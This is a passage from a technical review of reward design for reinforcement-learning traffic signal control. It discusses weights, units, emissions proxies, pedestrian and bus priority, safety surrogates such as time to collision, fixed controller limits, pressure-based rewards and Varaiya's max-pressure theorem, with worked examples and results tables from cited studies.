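The penalty on C discourages needless phase changes. Suppose traffic comes only from the north and south, and only in the first 80 seconds of every 120. A signal could stay red for the other 40 seconds or change every 10 seconds, and nobody would wait in either case. Without C, the reward would be the same for both, though any engineer would prefer the steady signal. But the penalty is large: one change lowers the reward as much as 20 cars standing for a full five-second decision interval, in addition to the effect of the lost time already reflected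 in the queue.

Wei and colleagues tested their agent on recorded traffic from Jinan, China. They compared it with fixed timings and with a rule that changes the lights once enough cars are waiting at red.

| Controller | Average reward | Average queue (vehicles) | Average time on the approach (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | −5.7 | 19.5 | 84.5 |
| Threshold rule | −35.3 | 16.6 | 64.8 |
| IntelliLight | −3.9 | 10.2 | 50.5 |

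The threshold rule cut average travel time by 20 seconds compared with fixed timings, yet its reward was far lower. Its queue and delay terms add up to only about −5, and phase changes can't subtract more than 5 per decision, so at least 25 points of the penalty must come from waiting time. Under such a rule, a few cars on a quiet road can wait a very long time because they never reach the threshold. The low reward may therefore reflect a real fault that average travel time doesn't show. A designer should record each term separately, because the total doesn't show which one lowered the reward.

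### Units and exchange rates

Suppose 20 cars are queuing and their waiting times add up to 900 seconds. If queue length and total waiting time have equal weights, the waiting term is 45 times as large as the queue term. If the program measures waiting in minutes instead, the waiting term is only 15, smaller than the queue term of 20.

Raising the weight on queue length to 45 would balance the two terms only at that moment, because the ratio between them is the average wait so far, which was 45 seconds. If the same 20 cars had stopped five seconds ago, the ratio would be 5. The weights are more useful as an exchange rate. With 45 on queue length and 1 on waiting time, the designer treats one more car in the queue as equivalent to 45 more seconds of total waiting time. A traffic engineer can debate that number more easily than a bare "0.25".

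IntelliLight defines waiting time in seconds, but its program probably used a larger unit, such as minutes. Under fixed timings in Jinan, the queue and delay terms alone add up to −5.7, which is the entire reported reward. If each of the 19.5 queuing cars had been standing for just 10 seconds, the waiting term would have added another −49. If the program did use minutes, anyone who rebuilds the reward from the paper's definition would give waiting time 60 times its original weight.

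Qi and colleagues kept all six of IntelliLight's weights but replaced the total queue with the variance of queue length across lanes. If six of 12 incoming lanes have ten cars each and the other six are empty, a weight of 0.25 gives a penalty of 15 for the total queue and 6.25 for the variance. If every queue doubles, the penalties are 30 and 25. With its weight unchanged, the new term therefore counts for little in light traffic and a lot in heavy traffic.

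Zheng and colleagues criticise weighted sums because small changes in the weights can lead to very different results, and designers have no principled way to choose them. This was part of their argument for using queue length alone. In 2023, Pan still used a six-term sum much like IntelliLight's.

### Normalisation

Normalising means dividing each measure by a typical value so that the terms have similar sizes. The simplest way is to use fixed reference values. If the approaches hold 80 cars and the designer takes 3,600 vehicle-seconds as a very bad total wait, dividing by these numbers puts both terms roughly between 0 and 1. The designer has still chosen an exchange rate, since one queued car now counts as much as 45 vehicle-seconds of waiting (3,600/80), but that choice can be easy to miss.

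Dividing by a value that changes with the traffic is riskier. In *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Koohy, Stein and colleagues test a reward that divides average speed by the highest speed among the vehicles on the approaches. Ten cars all crawling at 1 metre per second would get the top score of 1. They also divide the sum of waiting times by the longest wait. If that means the longest wait at the junction at that moment, ten cars give a penalty of 10 whether each has waited 10 seconds or 100. If nine have waited 10 seconds and one has waited 100, the penalty falls to 1.9, so the agent would earn a higher reward by holding one driver back.

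A third approach uses running statistics. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *C2T*, add a learned reward to a hand-written one. For each part, they subtract its recent average and divide by its recent standard deviation σ. This keeps any one part from swamping the others, and training became less stable when they left the step out. But it also cancels the designer's weights. If a measure x has average μ and weight λ, then

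(λx − λμ) / (λσ) = (x − μ) / σ

and λ has disappeared. Chen and colleagues multiply the learned part by a gradually rising weight before they normalise it. By their formulas, that weight can matter only while the running statistics are catching up with it.

Normalising with running statistics also changes the goal during training. Suppose a fixed penalty applies in 10 per cent of decisions, so each occurrence scores −3 after normalisation. Once the agent has learned to incur the penalty in only 1 per cent of decisions, each occurrence scores about −10, unless the program caps the score. A designer can avoid this by measuring how much each term varies under the existing controller and keeping those scales fixed throughout training.

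Unlike setting weights, scaling the whole reward affects only learning. *A DRL solution to help reduce the cost in waiting time* (2023) penalises the squared number of waiting bicycles and cars. Dividing this penalty by the largest value seen led the agent to poor policies, so the researchers divided by the mean instead. The first method probably failed because the largest value came from the chaos of early training. If 60 vehicles were once waiting, the divisor is 3,600, and the difference in penalty between five and six waiting vehicles is only about 0.003.

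### Double counting

Queue length, waiting time and delay overlap heavily. Every second, a standing car adds 1 to each of them, whereas a car crawling at 1 metre per second on a 50-kilometre-an-hour road adds 0.93 to delay and nothing to the other two. The crawling car therefore counts 93 per cent as much as the standing one if the reward is delay alone, but only 31 per cent as much if the three measures are weighted equally. The main effect of the extra terms is to make slow driving matter less, though the designer may have added them for completeness.

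Overlapping measures also leave a smaller share of the weight for other terms. If a reward has three terms that penalize standing cars and a designer adds a fourth for harsh braking, equal weights still put three quarters of the total on standing cars. It is better to choose one measure of congestion and add a term only for something that measure misses.

### Emissions as a goal

Carbon dioxide emissions are a natural candidate for such a term, or for the whole reward. In *Traffic Signal Control via Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Global Vehicle Emission*, Kővári, Szőke and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a reward that uses none of the standard traffic measures. Their agents beat a delay-based actuated controller on waiting time, queue length and emissions. These goals overlap because a car that stops at a red light burns fuel while it idles and when it accelerates.

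Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023), in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, asked which reward reduces CO₂ most. They simulated one junction in SUMO with two phases, north–south and east–west, and estimated CO₂ with SUMO's emission model. In one scenario, a car entered each road with a probability of 0.2 every second, about as much traffic as the junction could serve. In the other, the probability varied over the hour and peaked at 0.25, which caused temporary congestion. The agent observed vehicles' positions and speeds and chose a phase every five seconds. It was trained with a reward based on speed, queue length, braking, CO₂ itself or a mixture.

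The agent rewarded for low CO₂ stopped improving after the first simulated hour, and an agent rewarded for speed ended up with lower emissions than it did. A reward combining queue length and braking did even better, although neither measure worked well alone.

Schumacher and colleagues measured how closely each reward tracked emissions by calculating a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, across training episodes. Tau is based on whether, in each pair of episodes, the one with the higher reward also had higher emissions. A value of −1 means that the episode with the higher reward always had lower emissions, and +1 means that it always had higher emissions. The last column below converts tau into a share of pairs, ignoring ties.

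| Reward | Kendall's tau with CO₂ | Pairs in which the higher reward went with lower CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| CO₂ emissions | −1.00 | 100% |
| Queue length and braking | −0.89 | 95% |
| Speed | −0.83 | 92% |
| Queue length | −0.36 | 68% |
| Braking | +0.51 | 25% |

Braking was a misleading measure when used alone. A plausible reason is that a car standing at a red light isn't braking, so an agent can reduce braking by leaving cars queued with their engines idling.

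### Can the agent learn it, and does it track the goal?

Schumacher and colleagues turn these results into two tests. A reward is "informative" if an agent trained on it gets close to the best score that any of their agents achieved on that same measure:

|R_reached − R_best| < δ

A reward is "expressive" if its correlation with emissions is −0.30 or lower. Informativeness measures whether the agent can learn the reward, and expressiveness measures whether the reward tracks the goal. Only speed and the mixture of queue length and braking met both criteria. The CO₂ reward tracked the goal perfectly because CO₂ emissions were themselves the goal, but the agent couldn't learn it well. The agent could learn the braking reward, but that reward did not track emissions.

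The tests take little work, and a designer can apply them to any goal that a simulator can measure. But the best score in the first test comes from the agents in the experiment, so a reward can pass just because all of them did badly. The correlation is measured only on the policies an agent passed through during training, and a stronger agent might find policies for which it no longer holds. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary.

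The training settings may also explain some of the failures. The learning method estimates future rewards using an older copy of the agent's network, and each update to that copy extends the estimates by about one decision. The program updated the copy every 10,000 decisions, but training lasted only about 21,800. The agents could therefore account for rewards only roughly three decisions, or 15 seconds, ahead, despite a discount factor of 0.99. Accelerating cars emit more than idling ones, so turning a light green tends to raise emissions before it lowers them. Average speed rises as soon as a queue starts to move, which would suit an agent that accounts only for the next few seconds. With longer training, the CO₂ and queue rewards might have done much better, as the queue reward did in Manchester.

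### How sensitive the results are to weights

Schumacher and colleagues then tried nine pairs of weights for queue length and braking, from all braking to all queue length, and trained six agents on each. Equal weights gave the lowest emissions in both traffic scenarios. Agents trained with weights close to either extreme did about as badly as those trained on a single measure.

When queue length and speed were combined, emissions were low only if the weight on queue length was zero or close to it, even though each measure tracked emissions on its own. Schumacher and colleagues concede that they can't yet predict good combinations from the properties of the individual measures.

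The two scenarios show that rewarding the goal itself can work worse than rewarding a proxy, at least with this training method, but they are too simple to support recommending weights. Both use the same small junction and differ only in how much traffic arrives. A junction with turning lanes, lorries or a pedestrian phase could need different weights. The optimal weights of 0.5 and 0.5 also depend on the units in which the program measured queues and braking.

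### Speed and mass as stand-ins for emissions

The 2026 study of the "momentum" reward supports the finding on speed. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* defines the reward as

R = (m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ) / n

where m is a vehicle's mass and v its speed. With every mass set to 1, which makes this average speed, total CO₂ was 14.3 kilograms, compared with 16.8 under a queue reward and 16.2 under a reward for the change in waiting time, while the number of vehicles served was nearly the same. With only three training runs per reward, the gap between 14.3 and 16.2 could be chance.

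In a second experiment, with lorries, buses and motorcycles as well as cars, the reward weighted each vehicle's speed by its mass, as a proxy for fuel use, because getting a heavy vehicle moving again takes more fuel. CO₂ emissions were 12.5 kilograms with this reward and 12.8 kilograms with a reward based on the change in waiting time, but both figures varied by more than 5 kilograms, so the experiment gives no evidence that weighting by mass helps. A city also might not want a 12,000-kilogram bus to count as much as 60 motorcycles of 200 kilograms each, whether the bus is full or empty.

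### Choosing a policy after seeing the results

All these methods require the designer to fix the weights before seeing the policies they produce. Multi-objective methods postpone that choice. The designer trains agents with many different weights, or one agent that takes the weights as an input, and measures each resulting policy on every goal separately. The designer then discards any policy that another matches or beats on every goal. People choose from the remaining policies, called the Pareto front.

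The momentum study's results for identical vehicles can serve as a small example:

| Reward used in training | Average waiting time (s) | CO₂ per vehicle served (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | 9.3 | 25.7 |
| Change in waiting time | 4.4 | 24.7 |
| Average speed | 16.7 | 21.6 |

The queue-trained agent can be ruled out because the agent trained on the change in waiting time did better on both goals. The remaining choice is between 12 seconds less waiting per driver and 3 grams less CO₂ per vehicle. If further runs gave similar figures, a council could debate that choice without knowing anything about reward functions.

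Trying many weights takes more work as measures are added. In steps of one eighth, there are nine ways to divide the weight between two measures but 1,287 ways to divide it among six. A search over weights can also miss compromises. Suppose policy A causes no delay for main-road drivers and 10 units for side-road drivers, policy B does the reverse, and policy C causes 6 units for each group. Whatever the weights, either A or B has a weighted delay of 5 or less, while C's is always 6, so the search never picks C. Alternating A and B from day to day would average 5 units for each group, but on any given day one group would bear the whole delay. A designer can find C by setting a limit instead, for example by minimising main-road delay while keeping side-road delay below 7.

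### Learning the reward from a language model's judgements

Chen and colleagues try to avoid setting most of the weights by hand. Their program describes the traffic at a junction in a fixed text format, with units, that covers the current phase, queues, delay, throughput and signs of danger such as harsh braking. A large language model then reads two such descriptions and picks the one that reflects better traffic. From many of these choices, the researchers train a small network to give each traffic state o a score r(o), so that

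probability that the model prefers state 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(o₁) − r(o₂))/τ)

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the probability responds to a difference in scores. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. The language model plays no further part once the scores are learned. The signal agent receives the score on top of an ordinary reward based on pressure, except in states that the program classes as unsafe.

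On simulated networks in Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, Chen and colleagues report average travel times 7 to 10 per cent shorter than those of the baseline methods. When they removed the learned score, nearly all the gain disappeared. They also report fewer harsh-braking events and longer times to collision.

The new proxy is the language model's opinion of a written summary, which the small network approximates. The network's agreement with the model was 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.60 when the researchers shuffled the descriptions or removed the units. Two versions that both scored 0.78 led to travel times of 61.9 and 59.3 seconds, so agreement alone doesn't determine how well the signals work. These figures measure agreement with a language model, not with people, although Chen and colleagues call the reward "human-aligned".

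The learned score still weighs queues, delay and braking against one another, but nobody has written down the weights. A city could estimate some of them by changing one number in a description at a time and measuring how the score changes. The descriptions also list queues, pressure and delay separately, so the model may count the same congestion several times.

*C2T* mentions separate scores for safety, efficiency and energy, which would let a city choose among several policies, but it tests only a single combined score. It therefore does not yet show that changing the instructions to the language model changes the signals in the intended way.

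*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) makes such checks easier by starting from a known reward formula. The researchers describe the formula in words to a language model, which judges pairs according to that description. They can then compare the learned reward with the original formula. One of their targets for traffic is average speed, so even a perfect match would omit whatever average speed fails to capture.

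## Safety, pedestrians and buses: weights or fixed limits

Nearly all the rewards described so far count vehicles, so they leave out the number of people in each vehicle and anyone waiting at the kerb. Suppose a bus with 40 passengers is standing on a side road, ten cars with 12 people in total are standing on the main road, and whichever road gets green second waits an extra 15 seconds. Holding the bus adds 15 vehicle-seconds of delay and holding the cars adds 150, so a reward based on vehicle delay favours the cars.

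Person delay multiplies each vehicle's delay by the number of people inside and adds the time pedestrians spend waiting:

person delay = o₁d₁ + … + oₙdₙ + p₁ + … + pₘ

Here oᵢ is the number of people in vehicle i, dᵢ is that vehicle's delay, and pⱼ is the waiting time of pedestrian j. Holding the bus now adds 600 person-seconds of delay and holding the cars adds 180, so the bus should go first. If the bus had only ten passengers, the cars should go first because they carry 12 people. But if three pedestrians could also cross during the side road's green, the side road would have 13 people waiting and should go first.

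*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* reviews 44 studies of learned control at several junctions and finds only two with rewards that cover more than vehicles. Its reward is minus the number of people delayed at each moment, counting bus passengers, car occupants and pedestrians but not cyclists. The researchers tested it on a simulated Melbourne street with three junctions. In off-peak traffic, travellers were delayed by 87 seconds on average, compared with 138 under fixed timings from Webster's formula. Pedestrians waited 77 seconds on average instead of 317.

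Another learned controller in the same test cut pedestrian waits to 46 seconds, but average vehicle delay was 156 seconds instead of 98. The researchers think their own agent favoured vehicles because far more people were travelling in them. Person delay counts everyone's time equally, which doesn't guarantee anyone a short wait. If a lone pedestrian needs a separate phase that stops 52 people for 20 seconds, the phase adds 1,040 person-seconds of delay, about as much as leaving the pedestrian at the kerb for 17 minutes.

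In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a university campus road in Charlotte, North Carolina, with about 11 pedestrians for every vehicle. One agent controlled eight signals, and its reward penalised long queues and long waits for both groups. At twice the observed demand, average waits were 2.0 seconds for pedestrians and 20.5 seconds for vehicles, compared with 6.0 and 42.6 seconds under fixed timings.

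### Thirty rewards at a junction with pedestrians

Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton compared 30 rewards at the Greater Manchester junction from the earlier vehicle-only experiment. This time the agent could also choose a pedestrian stage, which stops all vehicles and gives green to all four crossings. Each reward had the form

R = a · (vehicle reward) + b · (pedestrian reward), with a + b = 1

They tried pedestrian weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 for the rewards based on waiting time, delay and throughput. As before, they trained ten agents per reward and kept the best. The table gives average waiting times in seconds for some of the rewards.

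| Reward or controller | Vehicles, 1,714 an hour | Pedestrians, same demand | Vehicles, 2,400 an hour | Pedestrians, same demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, adjusted by demand | 8.20 | 15.37 | 17.89 | 14.95 |
| Queue length | 7.87 | 16.47 | 19.80 | 17.94 |
| Waiting time, equal weights | 7.80 | 41.05 | 28.82 | 228.46 |
| Waiting time, 0.95 on pedestrians | 8.26 | 19.00 | 31.02 | 20.14 |
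| Delay, equal weights | 6.39 | 849.52 | 14.43 | 849.52 |
| Delay, 0.95 on pedestrians | 7.92 | 26.21 | 20.99 | 47.34 |
| Throughput, equal weights | 18.71 | 23.60 | 39.24 | 34.86 |
| Throughput, 0.95 on pedestrians | 26.28 | 101.07 | 74.10 | 74.46 |
| Vehicle actuation (no learning) | 10.62 | 38.36 | 38.10 | 56.32 |

Drivers had some of the shortest waits in the study under the delay reward with equal weights, because the agent almost never let pedestrians cross. If pedestrians arrive steadily during a half-hour run and nobody crosses, their average wait is about 900 seconds. With the speed reward, the agent let pedestrians cross within 15 seconds on average, which delayed each driver by about 2 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 in heavy traffic.

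The agent's short planning horizon probably explains much of this. The discount factor is 0.8 and the agent makes a decision every 0.6 seconds, so a pedestrian who waits indefinitely adds at most 0.6/(1 − 0.8), or 3 seconds, to the discounted penalty (if the program counts only waiting since the last decision). A car stopped for 12 seconds by the pedestrian stage adds 12. Under a queue reward, the same pedestrian adds up to 5 and the car adds only 1, because the program counts the queue once per decision, however long the decision lasts. The queue reward may therefore have worked without special weights by accident. With a longer horizon or equal intervals between decisions, a designer might need to set the weights.

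Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton consider it a major practical advantage that the speed and queue rewards needed no weight tuning. But their speed reward divides pedestrian waiting by a "desirable maximum", and choosing that maximum is another way of setting a weight.

Giving pedestrians more weight did not always shorten their waits. Under the throughput reward, raising their weight from 0.5 to 0.95 increased their average wait in light traffic from 24 to 101 seconds. A throughput reward counts each person who crosses, regardless of how long they waited, so a higher weight doesn't directly penalise long waits.

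The paper appears to contain two errors. Its formulas for the speed rewards add pedestrian waiting instead of subtracting it, which would reward the agent for making pedestrians wait. The short pedestrian waits in the results suggest that the program subtracted it correctly. For the speed reward without the demand adjustment, the results at the highest demand duplicate those for vehicle actuation at the lowest demand, so the true figures are unknown. Some of the agents have since controlled traffic at the real junction.

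### Bus priority with an adjustable weight

A city may want to favour buses more during the rush hour than at night. Adam and Schmidtner (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, trained agents that take the bus weight as an input, so an operator can change it without retraining. The rest of the weight goes to the delay of all vehicles, with an extra penalty if the worst-delayed tenth of other vehicles exceeds an average of 120 seconds. At one simulated New York junction, the average delays in seconds were:

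| Controller | Buses | Other vehicles | Worst-delayed tenth of other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 23.2 | 23.2 | 68.9 |
| Fixed timings with rule-based bus priority | 17.0 | 23.7 | 70.4 |
| Agent, bus weight 0.3 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 57.9 |
| Agent, bus weight 0.5 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 60.1 |
| Agent, bus weight 0.7 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 61.5 |

Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 saves 5.3 seconds per bus but adds 2.2 seconds per other vehicle. With 40 people in each bus and 1.2 in each car, this reduces total person delay only if there are fewer than about 80 cars per bus. The original traffic scenarios had about 285 other vehicles per bus before the researchers added bus services. The reward is also based on the number of buses rather than passengers, so a full bus and an empty one count the same.

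At a Chicago junction, raising the bus weight from 0.5 to 0.7 did not help buses. Their average delay rose from 30.7 to 32.9 seconds, while other vehicles' delay rose from 58.3 to 65.3 seconds and the average for the worst-delayed tenth rose from 174 to 198 seconds. At another Chicago junction, the agent did not beat rule-based priority on both bus delay and other vehicles' delay at any weight. Adam and Schmidtner recommend using high bus weights only in exceptional situations and lowering them if other drivers' delays pass a set threshold.

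### Limits in the signal controller

In the Manchester study, the agent requested stages from a simulated signal controller, which switched the lights only as fixed rules allowed. Whatever the agent has learned, such a controller can keep a light green for its minimum time, insert the yellow and all-red intervals, and block any combination of greens that would send conflicting traffic into the junction together.

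Designers can enforce fixed limits by restricting the agent's choices or overriding them. Poudel and colleagues let their agent choose only from predefined combinations of non-conflicting greens, and the program inserts the yellow automatically. Adam and Schmidtner let the agent request any phase, but the current phase stays if a change would break the 20-second minimum green. They also penalise such requests in the reward, which teaches the agent to avoid them, but the minimum green holds even if the agent keeps making them.

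The agent should train under the limits it will face on the street. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simulator that allowed any phase to follow any other, then ran them under American phase-order rules, some of which blocked about 43 per cent of phase changes. Travel times generally rose, though usually by less than when the agents' commands took effect late.

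A fixed limit guarantees only what it covers. The Manchester controller enforced its rules throughout, but pedestrians still waited 850 seconds in some runs because none of the rules capped their wait. A maximum wait after someone presses the button would have prevented this, just as a maximum red time limits the wait on a side road.

### Measuring danger without crashes

Crashes are too rare to use as a reward. Suppose a junction has five injury crashes a year and an agent decides every five seconds. The agent then makes about 1.3 million decisions per crash, and many crashes have little to do with the signal. If a change prevented one crash in five, a city would need about 36 years of records before the change and 36 years after it for the difference to reach two standard errors.

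SUMO's drivers avoid collisions by design, so its simulations don't provide crash data. Researchers instead use surrogate safety measures, which count near misses, or conflicts. *HERMES* (2026) explains that these measures are justified because conflicts and crashes arise from related failures, but conflicts are far more common.

The best-known surrogate is time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. For two vehicles in the same lane, *hia-gat* (2026), a study of motorway conflicts, calculates it as

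TTC = gap / (speed of the vehicle behind − speed of the vehicle in front)

If a car travelling at 14 metres per second is 12 metres behind one travelling at 8, it closes the gap at 6 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2 seconds. This calculation covers only vehicles in the same lane, so it misses a turning car that nearly hits a pedestrian. Post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, is better suited to crossing paths. If a pedestrian steps clear of a spot one second before a car reaches it, the post-encroachment time is one second.

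Hard braking is simpler to measure, since a program needs only one vehicle's speed over time. But drivers can brake hard without danger of a collision, and a distracted driver may not brake at all before a crash. An agent can also reduce braking by leaving cars standing at red, as in the emissions experiments.

Some researchers convert these measures into an estimated crash risk. US DOT's *Real-Time Crash-Risk Optimization at Signalized Intersections* (2023) describes a reward that estimates the likely number of crashes by extrapolating from the most extreme conflicts. *Multi-Objective reinforcement learning approach for improving safety at intersections* uses a specially calibrated crash prediction model. Such models can need detailed crash records, and Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) point out in *SafeLight* that most roads lack them.

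### SafeLight: a filter and a penalty compared

Du and colleagues compared several ways of adding the same left-turn safety rules to a signal agent. A protected left turn has its own green while oncoming traffic is stopped, whereas a driver making a permitted left turn must wait for a gap in oncoming traffic. One rule treats permitted turns as unsafe if the 85th percentile speed of oncoming traffic is above 45 miles an hour.

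The first version, SafeLight-Act, filters the agent's actions by changing the signal for any unsafe permitted turn to red. SafeLight-R does not change the action but adds a penalty to the reward. The penalty grows with the difference between the agent's preferences and those the rules recommend. SafeLight-Loss adds a similar penalty to the loss function used to train the neural network.

To produce collisions in SUMO, the researchers made simulated drivers more likely to ignore vehicles already in the junction. The results are therefore useful for ranking controllers under aggressive driving, but not for predicting how many crashes a real junction would have. The table gives averages over ten runs in one of their tests. The paper doesn't give a unit for delay.

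| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without safety rules | 10.66 | 24.5 |
| SafeLight-Loss | 13.07 | 3.8 |
| SafeLight-Act (filter) | 16.57 | 0.2 |
| SafeLight-R (reward penalty) | 16.60 | 0.0 |
| Weighted sum of delay and safety rewards | 20.02 | 0.8 |
| Fixed timings | 27.38 | 7.0 |

The filter and the reward penalty each removed nearly all the collisions, and each raised delay by about 56 per cent over the unprotected agent. Delay was still 39 per cent lower than under fixed timings. The 56 per cent figure may be less certain than it looks, because the table labels the unprotected agent with the name of a different learning algorithm.

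The penalty led to two fewer collisions than the filter in ten runs, too small a difference to show that the penalty is safer. In their other tests, Du and colleagues judged the penalty best in one setting and the filter best in two.

The collisions that the filter did not prevent involved yellow lights. In one case, a driver turned left on green while an oncoming driver entered on yellow. In another, a vehicle that had entered on yellow was still in the junction when conflicting traffic started. The filter's rules covered left turns but not clearance times, so it did not intervene. A city could address the second case with a longer all-red interval.

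### When pedestrians cross on red

Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating jaywalking behaviour in adaptive traffic signal control*, simulated pedestrians who may cross on red. About half always wait for green and 14 per cent cross at once. The rest become more likely to cross the longer they wait and the larger the gaps in traffic. The researchers trained some agents to reduce only delay and others to reduce both delay and the number of crossings on red. They gave the two terms equal weight after scaling each by the lowest and highest values seen so far.

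The table shows averages over 500 runs for a peak hour at a Melbourne junction. Safety cost is a monetary estimate of the danger to pedestrians from near misses.

| Controller | Crossings on red | Pedestrian delay (person-seconds) | Vehicle delay (user-seconds) | Pedestrian safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuated signals, everyone obeys | 0 | 73,845 | 77,334 | 128 |
| Actuated signals, some cross on red | 194 | 57,263 | 79,063 | 482 |
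| Agent rewarded on delay | 85 | 38,341 | 83,080 | 629 |
| Agent rewarded on delay and crossings on red | 78 | 36,872 | 86,406 | 421 |
| Same combined reward, different learning algorithm | 53 | 23,131 | 35,514 | 921 |

In the first two rows, pedestrian delay falls by 22 per cent only because some people stop waiting for green. Their safety cost nearly quadruples. A city that judged its signals by pedestrian delay alone could mistake the shorter delay for better service.

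Compared with rewarding delay alone, adding a penalty for crossings on red reduced them by 9 per cent and raised vehicle delay by 4 per cent. Safety cost also fell, from 629 to 421, but it varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. In moderate traffic, the combined reward again raised vehicle delay by 4 per cent, and safety cost fell from 536 to 182, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a benefit. Estimates of danger to vehicles varied too widely to show whether the penalty made vehicles safer.

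Crossings on red are an imperfect measure of danger, as the last row shows. The agent in that row had the fewest crossings on red and the least delay, but its pedestrian safety cost was more than twice that of the agent trained on the same reward with the original algorithm. Chan and colleagues included delay and crossings in the reward, but not the near misses that determine safety cost.

### What to fix and what to weigh

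A penalty lets the agent trade danger against delay, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a reward subtracts 500 person-seconds for each conflict. If an action causes one conflict and saves 100 people 4 seconds each, it gains only 400 person-seconds, so the agent avoids it. If the same action saves 150 people 4 seconds each, it gains 600, so the agent takes it. The agent would therefore accept more danger at rush hour than at midday. A city might defend this trade-off for mild rear-end conflicts, but hardly for giving a green light to a pedestrian crossing and the traffic that runs across it at the same time.

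An agent can't break a fixed limit to reduce delay, but engineers can set the limit at the wrong value. Suppose they allow 11.7 seconds for pedestrians to clear a 14-metre crossing, assuming people walk at 1.2 metres per second. Someone who walks at 0.8 metres per second will still be about 4.6 metres from the kerb when traffic starts. If the agent can't extend the interval, changing its reward won't fix this.

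An overcautious limit can also be dangerous. A long minimum green for vehicles makes pedestrians wait longer, and in Chan and colleagues' model longer waits lead more of them to cross on red. A fixed rule doesn't account for this effect, but a reward that includes both risks can balance them if the agent can observe how many people are waiting and for how long.

Conflicting greens, clearance times and the longest acceptable wait at a crossing are better treated as fixed limits than as weighted terms in the reward. Within those limits, a designer can use weights for bus delay, rear-end conflicts and ordinary pedestrian waiting.

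## Rewards for networks of signals

An agent can respect every limit at its own junction and still jam the next one. Suppose a single-lane road between two junctions is 150 metres long and holds 20 standing cars. Fifteen are already waiting there at a red light when the upstream agent gives green to ten more. Only five fit, but the next two or three drivers may follow them anyway and stop in the middle of the junction, blocking the cross street even for drivers who weren't going to use the full road. Engineers call this spillback. If the upstream agent's reward is minus its own queue, the reward rises as the cars leave, even though they have only moved from one queue to another.

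An agent with a long planning horizon has some reason to avoid this, since its own queue can't discharge once the exit road is full. But the extra delay at the downstream junction isn't counted in its reward.

A signal's timing alone can also disrupt traffic at a neighbouring junction. Wei and colleagues explain that engineers let a group of cars pass several junctions without stopping by delaying each green by the driving time from the previous signal. For junctions 300 metres apart and a speed of 13.9 metres per second, the delay is 21.6 seconds. If the downstream light instead turns red as the group arrives, the whole group stops again, and the downstream agent's reward falls because of the upstream signal's timing.

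### Pressure

Pressure also accounts for traffic on the exit road. In its simplest form, the pressure of a movement is the number of vehicles on the entering lane minus the number on the exit lane.

Suppose 12 cars are waiting for one movement and 10 are standing on its exit road, while 8 are waiting for another movement whose exit road is empty. A controller that serves the longest queue chooses the first movement. A controller that serves the movement with the highest pressure chooses the second, because its pressure is 8 and the first movement's is only 2.

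The standard formula, which Al Asif and colleagues set out, also considers where drivers will turn next:

pressure = x − (r₁y₁ + r₂y₂ + r₃y₃)

Here x is the number of vehicles waiting for the movement, y₁ to y₃ are the queues for the three turns at the next junction, and r₁ to r₃ are the shares of drivers who make those turns. This refinement can reverse the choice. If the ten cars on the first exit road are split 2, 6 and 2 between the turns, and the shares are 30, 40 and 30 per cent, they count as only 3.6. The first movement's pressure is then 8.4, slightly higher than the second's. To choose a phase, the controller multiplies each movement's pressure by its saturation flow and adds up the results for each phase.

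Raw vehicle counts also favour long roads. A 400-metre road with 20 vehicles has twice the count of a 100-metre road with 10, but half the density. *CityLight* (2024) warns that long roads may keep getting green while vehicles on other roads are trapped, and divides each count by road length. *PDLight* (2020) similarly argues that ordinary pressure does not account for how much traffic the lanes can hold.

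Other versions replace the count with delay, or give more weight to vehicles close to the junction. One uses accumulated delay on the entering lanes, so a movement with little traffic gains priority as its drivers wait. On the exit lanes, it uses only recent delay, to measure how congested they are now. Al Asif and colleagues simulated six versions on a grid of 64 junctions. The version that weights vehicles by position had the lowest average delay in most cases, but it needs the most detailed data. The best interval between decisions differed between versions, so they caution against treating the results as a general ranking.

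### What the max-pressure theorem guarantees

Varaiya proved in 2013 that max pressure, which gives green to the phase with the highest pressure, keeps the average total queue bounded whenever demand is strictly below the network's capacity. The rule needs no forecast of demand. Each junction uses only the queues on its entry and exit roads and the share of vehicles making each turn.

The proof is based on how the sum of the squared queue lengths changes. In the example, the low-pressure movement takes five cars from the road with 12 to the road with 10. This piles up the traffic and raises that pair's sum by 30, from 12² + 10² = 244 to 7² + 15² = 274. The high-pressure movement takes five cars from the queue of 8 to its empty exit, which spreads the traffic out and lowers the sum by 30, from 64 to 3² + 5² = 34.

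For any demand the network can serve with some capacity to spare, Varaiya showed that max pressure satisfies

expected change in the sum of squares ≤ k − ε · (size of the queues)

where k and ε are positive constants. Once the queues are large enough, the right-hand side is negative, so they tend to shrink. Adding up the inequality over a long period shows that the average size of the queues is at most k/ε. This number may be large, so the theorem does not promise short queues or short journeys.

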